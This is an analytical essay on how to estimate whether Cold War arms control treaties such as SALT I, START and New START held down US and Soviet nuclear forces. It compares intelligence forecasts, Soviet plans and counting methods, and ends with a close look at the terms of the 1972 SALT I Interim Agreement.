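# Did Cold War Arms Control Slow the Nuclear Buildup? Estimates of What Would Have Happened Without the Treaties

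## What the treaties limited and how nuclear forces are counted

Nuclear arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union meant agreeing to limit the weapons each could use to attack the other. *The Past and Future of Bilateral Nuclear Arms Control* (Woolf 2023) counts eight legally binding agreements that Washington and Moscow signed between 1972 and 2010. Seven limited offensive weapons and one limited missile defences. The last of the eight, New START, expired in February 2026 without a replacement (Kristensen and Korda 2026, *World nuclear forces*).

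Over the same decades the arsenals first grew and then shrank. *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1946-1989* (Norris and Cochran 1990) estimates that at the end of 1972, the year of the first agreements, the United States had 7,873 warheads on its long-range missiles and bombers and the Soviet Union had 2,573. By the end of 1986 the United States had 12,386 and the Soviet Union had 10,108. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which produced the agreements of 1972 and 1979, therefore coincided with steep growth. Both governments signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) in 1991, and the numbers then fell for two decades. The United States and Russia now each deploy fewer than 1,800 of these warheads.

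Those figures alone do not show that SALT failed or that START worked. Warheads might have multiplied even faster without SALT, and they might have fallen just as far without START because the Cold War was ending. Specialists disagree about what caused the decline. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits?*, credits arms control treaties with allowing the two countries "enormous reductions". According to Woolf, each government first lowered its own estimate of the weapons it needed, and the treaties then recorded the lower numbers. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2019) attributes the Russian decline to both START I and financial difficulties that slowed Moscow's new weapons.

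The timing of the cuts also does not settle whether START I caused them. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002* lists a US stockpile of 21,211 warheads at the end of 1990 and 11,536 at the end of 1993. START I did not enter into force until December 1994, but the United States had signed it by the end of 1993 and may have been cutting in anticipation.

### Launchers and warheads

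A warhead is the explosive device, and a missile or bomber carries it to the target. A missile's launcher may be a silo, a submarine's tube or a mobile vehicle. A strategic delivery vehicle is a long-range missile or heavy bomber able to strike the other superpower's homeland. These missiles are either land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) or submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs).

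When each missile carried one warhead, counting launchers also gave a fair count of missile warheads. This changed around 1970 with the arrival of MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile carry several warheads, each aimed at its own target.

The US Air Force, for example, had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos, each with a single warhead. In August 1970 it began installing the Minuteman III, which could carry three warheads, and by July 1975 the new missile filled 550 of the silos. Those silos could now hold 1,650 warheads instead of 550, though the number of launchers was the same.

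The increase in warheads was larger at sea, where the Poseidon missile could carry up to ten. Norris and Cochran count 1,710 U.S. missile launchers on land and at sea in both 1969 and 1978, while the warheads on them rose from 1,700 to 7,264. (The 1969 warhead total is ten lower than the launcher total because ten Minuteman missiles carried a radio transmitter for sending launch orders instead of a warhead.) Soviet ICBM launchers fell from 1,587 to 1,398 between 1975 and 1981, while the warheads on them rose from 1,917 to 5,302.

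Counting the warheads on a missile also takes some judgement. Before MIRVs, some missiles scattered two or three warheads around a single target. Many tables count the cluster as one warhead because it can hit only one place, but anyone studying warhead production has to count each one. The American submarine fleet of 1969 had 656 warheads by the first method and 1,552 by the second.

### Which warheads a total includes

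Besides strategic weapons, both countries built thousands of shorter-range weapons, which specialists call non-strategic or tactical. These included artillery shells, landmines, short-range missiles, bombs for smaller aircraft, and warheads for use at sea. Most of the agreements did not limit these weapons.

A second distinction concerns readiness. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running estimate, defines deployed strategic warheads as those on long-range missiles and at heavy-bomber bases. The military stockpile includes all deployed warheads and those stored in reserve, both long-range and short-range. It excludes retired warheads, which are intact but awaiting dismantlement. For early 2026, the estimate gives the United States 1,670 deployed strategic warheads, about 100 bombs at bases in Europe and 1,930 warheads in reserve, for a stockpile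 of 3,700. Another 1,342 retired warheads bring the full inventory to 5,042. An article could therefore accurately give the size of the American arsenal as 1,670, 3,700 or 5,042.

Reserve warheads matter because a government can put them back on missiles and bombers that have room for more, a step known as upload. Knox estimates that the United States could add some 950 warheads to its submarines in about six months.

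The table below compares total stockpiles with deployed strategic warheads. The totals for 1960 and 1964 come from CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, and the American totals for 1972 and 1986 come from the Natural Resources Defense Council. The other American totals are official figures. The one for the 1967 peak comes from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024), and the one for 1991 comes from a 2021 report of the same title by the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Woolf gives the Soviet peak. The strategic warhead counts through 1986 come from Norris and Cochran's 1990 paper. Those for 1991 come from the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2009) and Norris and Cochran's updated paper, *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (1997). The 2010 row comes from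 Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How Far Is Down?*, and the row for early 2026 comes from Kristensen and colleagues.

| Year | US total stockpile | US deployed strategic | Soviet/Russian total stockpile | Soviet/Russian deployed strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 20,434 | 3,127 | 1,605 | 354 |
| 1964 | 31,056 | 4,654 | 5,221 | 771 |
| 1967 | **31,255 (US peak)** | 5,330 | – | 1,349 |
| 1972 | 27,296 | 7,873 | – | 2,573 |
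| 1986 | 23,254 | 12,386 | **over 40,000 (Soviet peak)** | 10,108 |
| 1991 | 19,008 | over 10,000 | – | 10,164 |
| 2010 | about 5,000 | about 1,900 | about 8,000 | about 2,600 |
| 2026 | 3,700 | 1,670 | 4,400 | 1,796 |

The Soviet totals are the weakest part of the table. Moscow published almost nothing about its forces, and Norris and Cochran warn of many open questions about its tactical weapons, so the table gives a Soviet total only for some years. The Russian figure for 2010 probably includes retired warheads. Kristensen and Norris (2013) estimate in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* that Russia had about 8,500 intact warheads in 2013, of which only about 4,480 were in the military stockpile.

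The two American columns show that the total stockpile peaked in 1967, five years before the first agreement, and had fallen by about 8,000 warheads by 1986, while deployed strategic warheads more than doubled. The total fell because Washington cut its short-range weapons from 18,484 to 8,772 over those years, by the Natural Resources Defense Council's figures. No bilateral treaty limited those weapons at the time, so SALT did not cause the decline in the total.

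### What each agreement counted

The Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, and Woolf both summarise the agreements. By year of signature, they counted the following:

- 1972, Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty: launchers and interceptors for defence against ballistic missiles
- 1972, SALT I Interim Agreement: launchers for ICBMs and SLBMs
- 1979, SALT II (never in force): strategic delivery vehicles, with a separate count of launchers for MIRVed missiles
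- 1987, Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty: ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, all of which both sides gave up
- 1991, START I: strategic delivery vehicles and the warheads assigned to them by rule
- 1993, START II (never in force): deployed strategic warheads, with a ban on MIRVed ICBMs
- 2002, Moscow Treaty: deployed strategic warheads, with no agreed rules for counting them
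- 2010, New START: deployed strategic warheads, deployed delivery vehicles, and launchers whether deployed or not

Until 1991, no agreement capped the total number of warheads a country could deploy. The 1972 launcher limits did not restrict MIRVs, which accounted for most of the growth in missile warheads. Kristensen and Norris point out that none of these agreements required the destruction of warheads. The treaties covered missiles, launchers and bombers, and a warhead removed from a missile could go into storage. The largest cuts in short-range weapons came outside the treaties, through unilateral pledges that the U.S. and Soviet presidents made in 1991.

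When the treaties began to count warheads, they used rules that assigned each force a number of "accountable" warheads, which can differ a good deal from the number actually there. New START counted every heavy bomber as one warhead, though a B-52H can carry 20 cruise missiles. Knox reports 43 deployed American bombers, which the treaty counted as 43 warheads, and an estimated 300 warheads at their bases. One reason for the rule, according to the US government, was that few or no bombers have weapons on board on an ordinary day.

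### The treaty effect

Whether an agreement changed a force is a question about two numbers. One is the force that existed under the agreement. The other is the force the state would have had without it, the no-treaty baseline, which nobody can observe and which analysts have to reconstruct from the plans and forecasts of the time. The difference between them is the treaty effect:

treaty effect = no-treaty baseline − actual force

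Suppose a treaty limits a country to 1,500 launchers, and the country has exactly 1,500. If its government would have built 2,000 without the treaty, the treaty effect is 500, and the limit was binding because it kept the country below the number it would otherwise have had. If the government had planned on 1,500 anyway, the effect is zero, even though the country complied fully. If it had planned on 1,400 but built 1,500 because of the limit, the effect is minus 100, so the treaty added 100 launchers.

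Whether an arsenal grew or shrank is not part of this subtraction. A treaty can have a large effect even if the arsenal grows, as long as it would have grown much more without the treaty. An arsenal can also shrink sharply without the treaty having any effect.

The answer also depends on whether one counts launchers or warheads. A cap on launchers may reduce their number but leave the number of warheads the same as it would have been without the cap, or even higher, if the government loads more warheads on each missile it is allowed to keep. This shift from weapons a treaty limits to weapons it does not is called substitution. An estimate of the effect of SALT I therefore has to specify which weapons it covers and by which year.

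Both numbers also need to follow the same counting method, because the methods can differ by as much as the effects being estimated. The Pentagon publicly reported 5,700 American strategic warheads in mid-1972. Norris and Cochran give 6,340 at the end of 1971 and 7,873 at the end of 1972, and they attribute such gaps mainly to the bombers, whose true loads the Pentagon kept secret. An analyst who took a baseline from one series and the actual force from the other could find an effect of a thousand warheads that came only from the change of method.

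Soviet warhead totals are also uncertain because Norris and Cochran did not know how many warheads each MIRVed Soviet ICBM carried, and believed that American intelligence agencies did not know either. They assumed that each missile carried either the most it could hold or the number assigned to it under SALT or START rules, though they thought it unlikely that every missile was full. For those missiles, the estimate of the actual force may therefore already reflect treaty counting rules, and a baseline has to assume the same number of warheads per missile before one can be subtracted from the other.

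## How forces without a treaty are estimated

Anyone who credits SALT with holding down the number of missiles, or blames it for failing to, has assumed a number for the world without SALT. Political scientists call such a no-treaty baseline a counterfactual, a description of something that did not happen. Many historians distrust counterfactuals as speculation, but Fearon (2011), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, notes that scholars of international relations routinely test explanations by imagining a case in which the supposed cause was absent.

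Analysts have six main ways to estimate how large nuclear forces would have been without a treaty. They project past production forward, use intelligence forecasts from the time, use governments' plans, compare weapons or states under limits with those without limits, look at what happens after a limit lapses, or model the arms race mathematically. All six methods are open to error, and the errors can be larger than the treaty's effect.

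### Tests for a sound counterfactual

The usual checklist comes from Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*. The University of Turku's *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (2020) goes through its six tests one by one. Applied to an arms treaty, they come to roughly this:

- Clarity: change one cause at a time, and specify both the cause and the outcome. "No SALT I" could mean that the talks never began or that they collapsed in 1972, and a collapse would have soured relations in a way that no talks at all might not have.
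- Logical consistency: the assumptions that lead from the changed cause to the outcome must fit with each other and with the change itself. An analyst fails this test by imagining a Soviet leadership too hostile to sign anything and then assuming that it would have held back missiles to avoid alarming Washington.
- Historical consistency: alter as few well-established facts as possible. A breakdown of the talks in their last weeks requires less rewriting than a Soviet Union without Leonid Brezhnev.
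- Theoretical consistency: rely on assumptions that agree with what scholars already know, for instance about how armed forces and weapons makers win money for their projects.
- Statistical consistency: respect known frequencies. If new missiles usually enter service late, a baseline in which all of them arrive on time is too high.
- Projectability: draw out something else that the assumptions imply, and check it. Someone who assumes that Soviet factories would have kept up their pace can look at the pace for weapons that no treaty limited.

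A well-known example of the test of logical consistency comes from economic history. Robert Fogel argued that the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the nineteenth century without railroads, partly because the internal combustion engine would have been invented sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster replied that a theory of invention strong enough to imply that cars would have come 50 years earlier should also imply that railroads would have been invented.

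Lebow's *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (2000) calls many of the criteria that social scientists have proposed for judging counterfactuals "unrealistic and overly restrictive". Lebow argues that ordinary history also depends on inference, because documents seldom prove why leaders acted as they did. The University of Turku commentary objects to the rule that a counterfactual should alter few facts. A far-fetched change can still point to a real cause, although it is harder to evaluate because history may offer no similar case.

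Levine (2015), in *Arms reduction and alternate Cold War histories*, responded to the physicist Frank von Hippel, who had imagined a Cold War with earlier arms reductions. Levine questioned whether anyone could change the date of the agreements and leave everything else as it was, since the superpowers were also competing in ideology, economics, technology and espionage. An earlier agreement might even have led to a worse ending. This is a fair objection to claims about how the Cold War would have ended, but a weaker one to estimates of how many launchers Moscow would have had five years later, because missiles take years to develop and much of the force was already in place or on order.

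The wording of the question can also change the answer. Lebow and Philip Tetlock asked foreign policy experts when a peaceful end to the Cuban missile crisis had become inevitable, and also when every more violent ending had become impossible. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the experts saw more room for other outcomes when they considered the violent endings. Someone who asks what SALT prevented may likewise reach a larger estimate than someone who asks what Moscow would have built.

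### Extending past production

The simplest method is to measure how fast a state was adding weapons before the treaty and assume it would have continued at that rate. Historians use the same method in other fields. Lebow describes how Jay Winter used life insurance data to project prewar British death rates into the war years, then compared the projection with the actual rates to work out the age structure of Britain's war losses. The projection is fairly reliable because death rates change slowly in peacetime.

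Governments tend to develop a new type of missile, install it quickly for a few years and stop when the silos are full. An analyst who estimates the baseline by extending the trend from the years of rapid installation will therefore get a figure that is far too high, while extending the trend from the years before, when few were installed, will give one that is too low.

Projections of the Soviet ICBM force without a treaty depend heavily on which years of growth the analyst extends. Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) gives yearly counts of the force from Soviet documents, leaving out the oldest missiles. If each cluster of warheads aimed at a single target counts as one, the force grew from about 1,710 warheads in 1975 to 2,480 in 1976. At that pace, it would have reached about 9,400 by 1985. Podvig also writes that Moscow was adding about 500 warheads a year in the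 mid-1970s, which would have brought the force to about 7,000 by 1985. The actual force that year had about 6,100 warheads, counted the same way. The apparent treaty effect is therefore about 3,300 warheads at the first growth rate and 900 at the second.

### Intelligence forecasts

The main American forecasts of Soviet forces were the National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), which US intelligence agencies jointly prepared in secret, usually every year. An analyst can use a forecast for a later year as the baseline. Defenders of SALT I relied on 1972 projections of Soviet submarines, and the Congressional Budget Office made projections in 1986 for the debate over SALT II. The method's big advantage over hindsight is that the forecasters did not know how things would turn out, but their forecasts were often wrong.

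Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* reprints the summary of an April 1989 CIA review of past U.S. forecasts of Soviet forces. In the early 1960s, the intelligence agencies took Nikita Khrushchev's boast that the Soviet Union would turn out ICBMs "like sausages" seriously, and they forecast far too many. Overhead photographs then showed only a few missiles, so the agencies cut their forecasts just as Moscow was about to begin a massive buildup. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, a history of these estimates, they went on to underestimate ICBM launchers by about as much as they had overestimated them in the previous decade. If the superpowers had signed a treaty in 1965, an analyst who compared the later buildup with that year's forecasts would have concluded that the treaty increased the number of Soviet missiles.

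Forecasts of the 1970s were much more accurate about the number of delivery vehicles, mainly because of SALT. By 1971 the agencies assumed that Moscow would stay within the coming SALT ceiling, and projections based on that assumption matched the force the Soviet Union deployed. These forecasts are less useful as baselines because they already include the treaty. Subtracting the actual force from them gives an effect near zero whether or not SALT restrained the Soviet buildup.

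The number of warheads also fell between the high and low projections that the agencies made from 1970 to 1977, but the reviewers attributed the mid-decade result to luck. Analysts had expected about half as many warheads on each submarine missile as the Soviet Union installed, and they had expected new MIRVed missiles to replace old ones much faster than they did. These errors cancelled out in the total, but they would not in an estimate of a treaty's effect on submarines alone or ICBMs alone.

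In every NIE from 1974 to 1986, the agencies overestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would replace its delivery vehicles. In 1975 they predicted that it would replace over 90 percent of them within ten years, but it replaced less than 60 percent. In 1985 they expected it to replace virtually all its ICBMs in the next ten years. When the CIA reviewed the forecasts, more than a third of that time had passed and only about 10 percent of the force was new. The CIA's *Soviet Forces and Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict Through the Mid-1990s* (1986) repeated the forecast for nearly all the long-range missiles and bombers then deployed. One cause of the overestimates was that analysts based their forecasts on the deployment rates of the late 1960s, which the Soviet Union never came close to again.

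The reviewers also checked when new weapons entered service. Of 17 systems that the agencies had forecast since 1970, ten arrived later than predicted, six on time and one early. The reviewers said the late arrivals occurred because the agencies had misunderstood what the Soviet military wanted, some programmes had run into serious technical trouble, and Moscow had slowed others to conform to arms control limits.

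Slowing a programme to stay within a limit is a treaty effect, but the reviewers' summary does not quantify it. A forecast can therefore turn out too high because a treaty worked, because the forecasters were wrong, or for both reasons, and subtracting the actual force from the forecast cannot separate the two. An analyst can at least correct for the usual delay before crediting a treaty with the remaining gap.

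The forecasters warned against relying too much on their numbers. In October 1972, five months after SALT I was signed, they wrote in the CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* that they had never had solid evidence about the content of future Soviet programmes and did not expect to get any. They were confident about the next two years or so, because any weapon Moscow could deploy by then was already in service or in late development.

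Some NIEs came closer to a proper counterfactual by projecting forces both with and without a treaty. The State Department's *Soviet Strategic Defenses*, the text of a 1972 NIE, has four such "force models". Two stay within the ABM Treaty, one with minimum effort and the other with the effort the agencies thought likely. The other two assume the treaty has ended. One of these continues the arms competition as it was before the agreements, and the other assumes a maximum effort short of war.

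The difference between the likely force under the treaty and the force under renewed competition reflects more than the treaty's effect, because the likely model also assumes that Washington and Moscow keep their other agreements and reach new ones. The agencies called the models strictly illustrative and described projections beyond five years as highly speculative. Three senior military intelligence officers recorded their fundamental disagreement with parts of that section.

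### Plans in the archives

A government's own plans are better evidence of what it meant to build than a rival's guesses. Researchers find the planned force for a given year, ideally in a document from before the treaty, and compare it with the force that existed. Plans can also be wrong, because ministries ask for more than they get and programmes fail. In 1985, for example, the Soviet Union planned to reinforce all its missile silos in the 1990s to withstand the same high blast pressure, but it apparently never did.

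Podvig's main source for Soviet plans is the collection of Vitalii Kataev, a missile engineer who worked from 1974 to 1990 in the Communist Party department that oversaw the defence industry. Kataev later served on President Mikhail Gorbachev's staff. The Hoover Institution, an archive and research centre at Stanford University, acquired the papers in 2002. *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers* (Porfirenko, 2007) lists 20 boxes of diaries, working notes, reports, instructions for Soviet negotiators and tables of weapons, along with computer discs and recorded interviews.

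The Kataev papers are one official's files, so researchers cannot treat them as the records of the Soviet General Staff. They include copies and personal notes as well as official documents, and many items are undated. Podvig (2021) translated one undated note, which argued for mobile missiles, and could not find it in the archive's guide although it was certainly in the collection. Kataev arrived in Moscow after the leadership had settled the main lines of the missile programme. Podvig's figure for the planned number of warheads rests on a page in the Kataev papers and on an interview in 2002 with G. K. Khromov, a former official of the Soviet Military Industrial Commission.

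### One force and several baselines

Podvig's figures allow a comparison of a forecast, a plan and an actual force for the same weapons. The forecast is the CIA's 1974 National Intelligence Estimate, *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Conflict Through 1985*. Podvig reports that its low projection for the mid-1980s was about 7,000 Soviet ICBM warheads and its high projection was 14,000, which would have meant an average of ten on each of some 1,400 launchers. Soviet planners intended to have 6,200 to 6,500 warheads by the early 1980s and to stay at that level for the rest of the decade.

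Podvig lists the missiles of 1985 by type, with the number of warheads on each, so multiplying gives the actual total. The names in brackets are the American ones.

| Missiles deployed in 1985 | Number | Warheads on each | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-36MUTTH (SS-18) | 278 | 10 | 2,780 |
| UR-100NUTTH (SS-19) | 360 | 6 | 2,160 |
| MR UR-100UTTH (SS-17) | 140 | 4 | 560 |
| Four types with a single warhead | 437 | 1 | 437 |
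| UR-100K (SS-11) with a cluster of three | 172 | 1 or 3 | 172 or 516 |
| Missiles listed under a command system | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,397 | | 6,109 or 6,453 |

The two totals differ only in how they count the clusters. The next table subtracts the force from each baseline. The last column gives ranges because there are two ways of counting and, for the Soviet plan, because the plan itself has a range. The 1981–82 forecast was for 1988, when the force in Podvig's table had 6,258 to 6,502 warheads.

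| Baseline | ICBM warheads | Apparent treaty effect |
|---|---|---|
| NIE of 1974, high projection | 14,000 | 7,550 to 7,890 |
| NIE of 1974, low projection | 7,000 | 550 to 890 |
| NIEs of 1975–79, highest | 9,000 | 2,550 to 2,890 |
| NIEs of 1975–79, lowest | 6,500 | 50 to 390 |
| NIEs of 1981–82, for 1988 | 10,000 | 3,500 to 3,740 |
| Soviet plan | 6,200 to 6,500 | −250 to 390 |

The force and the treaties are the same in every row, but the apparent effect ranges from almost 8,000 warheads to about zero. With the Soviet plan as the baseline, the possible effect is about as large as the difference between the two ways of counting clusters, so the figures are too imprecise to show whether there was any effect. The force also stayed at the planned level, with about 6,300 to 6,460 warheads in 1990.

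The plan deserves more weight than the forecasts. It came from the people building the missiles, while the American projections came from analysts who admitted they had little evidence of Soviet intentions. The forecasts also rest on different assumptions about the treaties. Podvig notes that the 10,000 figure assumed Soviet non-compliance with SALT II, which makes it a true no-treaty forecast, but the agencies' main projections had assumed the SALT ceiling on delivery vehicles since 1971.

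Even so, the plan implies a treaty effect of zero only if Soviet planners were not already expecting limits. They set their targets during an internal dispute of the late 1960s and early 1970s, which participants called the "small civil war", when SALT I was also under negotiation. American analysts were building the SALT ceiling into their projections a year before the signing, and Soviet planners may have done the same. If they did, the target of 6,200 to 6,500 already reflected SALT and cannot serve as a no-treaty baseline.

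Podvig thinks that internal causes mattered more than arms control. Moscow chose its three new MIRVed missiles largely to satisfy the rival design bureaus and to keep down the cost of converting silos, which was apparently the main limit on how many it deployed. The warhead target stayed the same while the missiles meant to reach it changed, which suggests that planners were working towards a number they wanted. Podvig is cautious, though, writing that internal factors and "not necessarily" arms control limited the programme.

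Podvig's own table contains some evidence on the other side. It lists 1,398 Soviet ICBMs for every year from 1980 to 1990 except 1985, when there were 1,397. Over that time Moscow deployed 288 mobile Topol missiles and dozens of rail-mobile ones, and retired other missiles in almost exactly equal numbers. That regularity is hard to explain without a ceiling on launchers. A ceiling would also have made converting existing silos more attractive, so the emphasis on conversion costs fits both explanations.

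Podvig found that Soviet designers had also considered versions of two missiles, one with as many as 38 warheads and the other with as many as 18, which SALT II later ruled out. Moscow may have dropped them as impractical anyway. The available documents record the target and the options, but Podvig does not report what the planners assumed about SALT when they chose among them. Dated minutes from the early 1970s might show this.

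### Comparisons, lapsed limits and models

Another approach compares the weapons a treaty limited with those it did not, without relying on plans or forecasts. The analyst measures how fast each group was growing before and after the treaty and treats the change in the gap between the growth rates as the treaty's effect. The comparison overstates the effect on the total force when a state substitutes unlimited weapons for limited ones. If a treaty leads a state to build 100 fewer missiles and 100 more bombers, the comparison gives an effect of 200, although the state has as many delivery vehicles as it would have had without the treaty. Such substitution was possible under SALT I, which did not limit bombers or the missiles they carried.

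The number of weapons not limited by a treaty may also change for unrelated reasons. American short-range warheads, for example, fell in number while strategic warheads multiplied. Taken literally, that comparison would imply that SALT helped cause the strategic growth.

Comparing states that have treaties with states that don't is also difficult. Bonin (2016), in *Balance of Threat, Balance of Mind*, argues that whether rivals accept limits depends on the military balance, the level of hostility between them and how far they think alike about the purpose of nuclear weapons. Each of these conditions could also affect the size of an arsenal directly. Bonin observes that the United States and China have had very little official exchange on nuclear restraint, while Washington and Moscow kept talking through decades of confrontation. If China's forces developed differently from Russia's, the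 absence of a treaty is only one of several possible reasons.

When a treaty lapses, analysts can check whether the state's forces grow past the old limit, as they should if the limit was binding. Growth can appear quickly if the state adds warheads to existing missiles (upload), but new missiles take years to design, test and deploy. An arsenal that has not grown two years after a treaty ends is therefore weak evidence that the treaty had no effect. Growth can also mislead, because a state may be responding to a new rival or technology that appeared at about the same time. Governments can prepare for a known expiry date, so the change may begin before the limit ends.

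Formal models try to calculate the whole race. The best known is that of the British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson. If *x* and *y* are the arsenals of two rivals, each changes over time as follows:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The coefficients *k* and *l* measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's weapons, *a* and *b* measure how far the cost of its own arsenal holds it back, and *g* and *h* stand for what it would build regardless of the rival. When *ab* is greater than *kl*, the race settles down, and the first side ends with

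x = (kh + bg) / (ab − kl)

An analyst estimates the coefficients from the years before a treaty and runs the equations forward to get the baseline. Small errors in the coefficients can change the baseline greatly. If two identical rivals would each build 100 warheads a year regardless (*g* and *h*), with a cost coefficient of 0.20 and a reaction coefficient of 0.15, each ends up with 2,000 warheads. If the reaction coefficient is 0.18, each ends up with 5,000. Few historical series, least of all the Soviet ones, are good enough to tell 0.15 from 0.18.

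The sources also disagree about whether Moscow was reacting much to Washington, which is central to the action-reaction argument for the ABM Treaty. Podvig attributes the Soviet buildup mainly to the inertia of the military-industrial complex. A 1976 CIA review, which Garthoff also reprints, concluded that Moscow had moved steadily towards ambitious goals without much concern that Washington might step up its own programmes. The CIA's *Watching the Bear*, by contrast, criticises intelligence estimates for almost never allowing that Soviet programmes might respond to American policy. If the reaction was weak, the model reduces to each side's own habits and costs, and adds little to a study of Soviet plans.

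### Compliance and the selection problem

Washington and Moscow mostly kept their nuclear agreements, and it is natural to take this as a sign that the agreements worked. In the 1990s, scholars including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes drew a similar lesson about treaties in general. They argued that states usually comply without much threat of punishment, and that most violations come from ambiguous texts, a lack of capacity, or unexpected social and economic changes.

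Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that high compliance may only show that treaties ask for little. In their analogy, a school orchestra whose rehearsals are cut by 75 percent switches to easier pieces, so it plays no more wrong notes than one in the next district. The school board wrongly concludes that rehearsals are useless. States likewise choose what to agree to, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break.

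They therefore proposed measuring a treaty's depth of cooperation, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The treaty effect is similar, but it uses the force the state actually had instead of the level the treaty requires.

Downs and colleagues also explained why shallow treaties might be common. They modelled two states that would each set a 100 percent tariff without an agreement. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating, so preventing cheating takes a longer punishment. A threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even a threat to retaliate forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. If states are unwilling to punish each other, one would expect them to sign agreements that need little punishment, and to comply with them.

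Of the arms agreements the United States had made since 1945, they judged both SALT agreements shallow. SALT I froze ICBM launchers at the existing number, and SALT II left room for total weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. They considered the INF Treaty and START deeper, but were unsure how much deeper, because their baseline was the behaviour of a Soviet system that had since disappeared. Their example of a clearly demanding treaty was the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited battleships and aircraft carriers. It also had the worst record of violations. The Japanese battleship *Yamato*, for example, was 95 percent heavier than announced.

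By this argument, good compliance is weak evidence that a treaty had an effect, but showing that the effect was small would still require a baseline. Where no better estimate exists, Downs and colleagues suggest using either the situation on the day of signing or its yearly rate of change extended forward, and they admit that both are crude. For a growing arsenal, the two can lead to opposite conclusions. A freeze at the current number requires no change from the first baseline but may require a large one from the second. Their conclusion about SALT I therefore depends partly on whether the Soviet buildup was already ending in 1972.

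Jana von Stein put the same problem in statistical terms in 2005. States that join a treaty may differ from those that stay out in ways that would have produced the same behaviour anyway, so that the treaty screens states without constraining them. When von Stein used a method designed to allow for unobserved differences between states, most of the apparent effect of an International Monetary Fund rule against restrictions on certain payments disappeared. Beth Simmons, whose earlier study had found a strong effect, and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year that a treaty can both screen and constrain, and that von Stein's result depended on strong statistical assumptions. They again found a substantial effect when they compared states that had joined with similar states that had not.

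Neither technique transfers easily to nuclear arms control. The payments rule had many members and non-members over many years, while the SALT agreements had only two parties and there was no comparable pair of superpowers outside them. The analyst therefore has to work out from documents what a government intended before it knew which limits were coming, and whether it still wanted a weapon when it gave it up.

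The Soviet Temp-2S, a mobile ICBM with a single warhead, shows why the second question matters. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union planned to deploy about 260 of them by 1985, but it agreed to eliminate the missile during the SALT II negotiations. If the estimate relies only on that plan, the agreement prevented about 260 missiles. But according to Podvig, the Soviet Union had found the missile unsatisfactory, and in 1977 it began work on another mobile ICBM, the Topol, and had deployed 99 of them by 1985.

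## The SALT I Interim Agreement

When the Nixon administration asked Congress to approve the Interim Agreement in the summer of 1972, officials conceded that the Soviet Union would have more missiles than the United States under its terms, but argued that it would have even more without the agreement. Critics disputed this no-treaty baseline within weeks. The Soviet Union later scrapped missiles and submarines to stay within the limits, which gives some evidence about who was right.

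President Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the agreement in Moscow on 26 May 1972, the same day as the ABM Treaty. It took effect in October and ran for five years, during which the two governments hoped to negotiate a fuller treaty.

### What the two sides froze

The *Interim Agreement* (1972) barred each side from starting to build more fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, but allowed it to finish those already under construction. The agreement gives no number for land-based missiles. In the letter submitting it to Nixon, the State Department (1972) counted 1,054 American launchers and estimated the Soviet total at about 1,618.

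A protocol to the agreement set explicit limits on submarines. The Soviet Union could have 740 launchers on nuclear-powered submarines without giving anything up. Beyond that, it had to dismantle an old launcher for every new one, beginning no later than the new submarine's first sea trials. The old launcher could be on an older submarine, or on land if it belonged to a type of ICBM first deployed before 1964. These replacements could bring the Soviet total to at most 950 launchers and 62 modern submarines. The United States could do the same above 656 launchers, mainly by giving up its 54 old Titan missiles.

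| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, May 1972 | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| SLBM launchers allowed without trading | 656 | 740 |
| SLBM launchers allowed after trading | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |
| ICBM and SLBM launchers together | 1,710 | about 2,358 |

Trading land-based launchers for sea-based ones did not change the total in the last row. The Soviet total was 38 percent higher than the American one, and this became the main political complaint against the agreement.

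The agreement separately limited heavy missiles by barring both sides from converting launchers for light or pre-1964 missiles into launchers for modern heavy ones. Only the Soviet Union had a modern heavy missile, the SS-9, so in practice the rule froze the Soviet heavy force at about 310 launchers.

The two governments never agreed on what counted as a "heavy" missile. The Americans proposed a dividing line of 79 cubic metres, the Soviets refused, and the American delegation then announced that it would treat any missile significantly bigger than the largest existing light one as heavy. Both sides did agree not to increase the dimensions of silos by more than 10 to 15 percent, but this still allowed much larger silos, because one 15 percent wider and 15 percent deeper has about 50 percent more volume.

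In 1974 the Soviet Union began to replace its light SS-11 with the SS-19, which was more than 60 percent larger by volume, according to the Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979), a conservative critique. By 1985 the SS-19 carried about a third of all Soviet ICBM warheads. The agreement held the number of heavy launchers steady while much of the Soviet growth went into a missile just below the heavy category, a small case of substitution.

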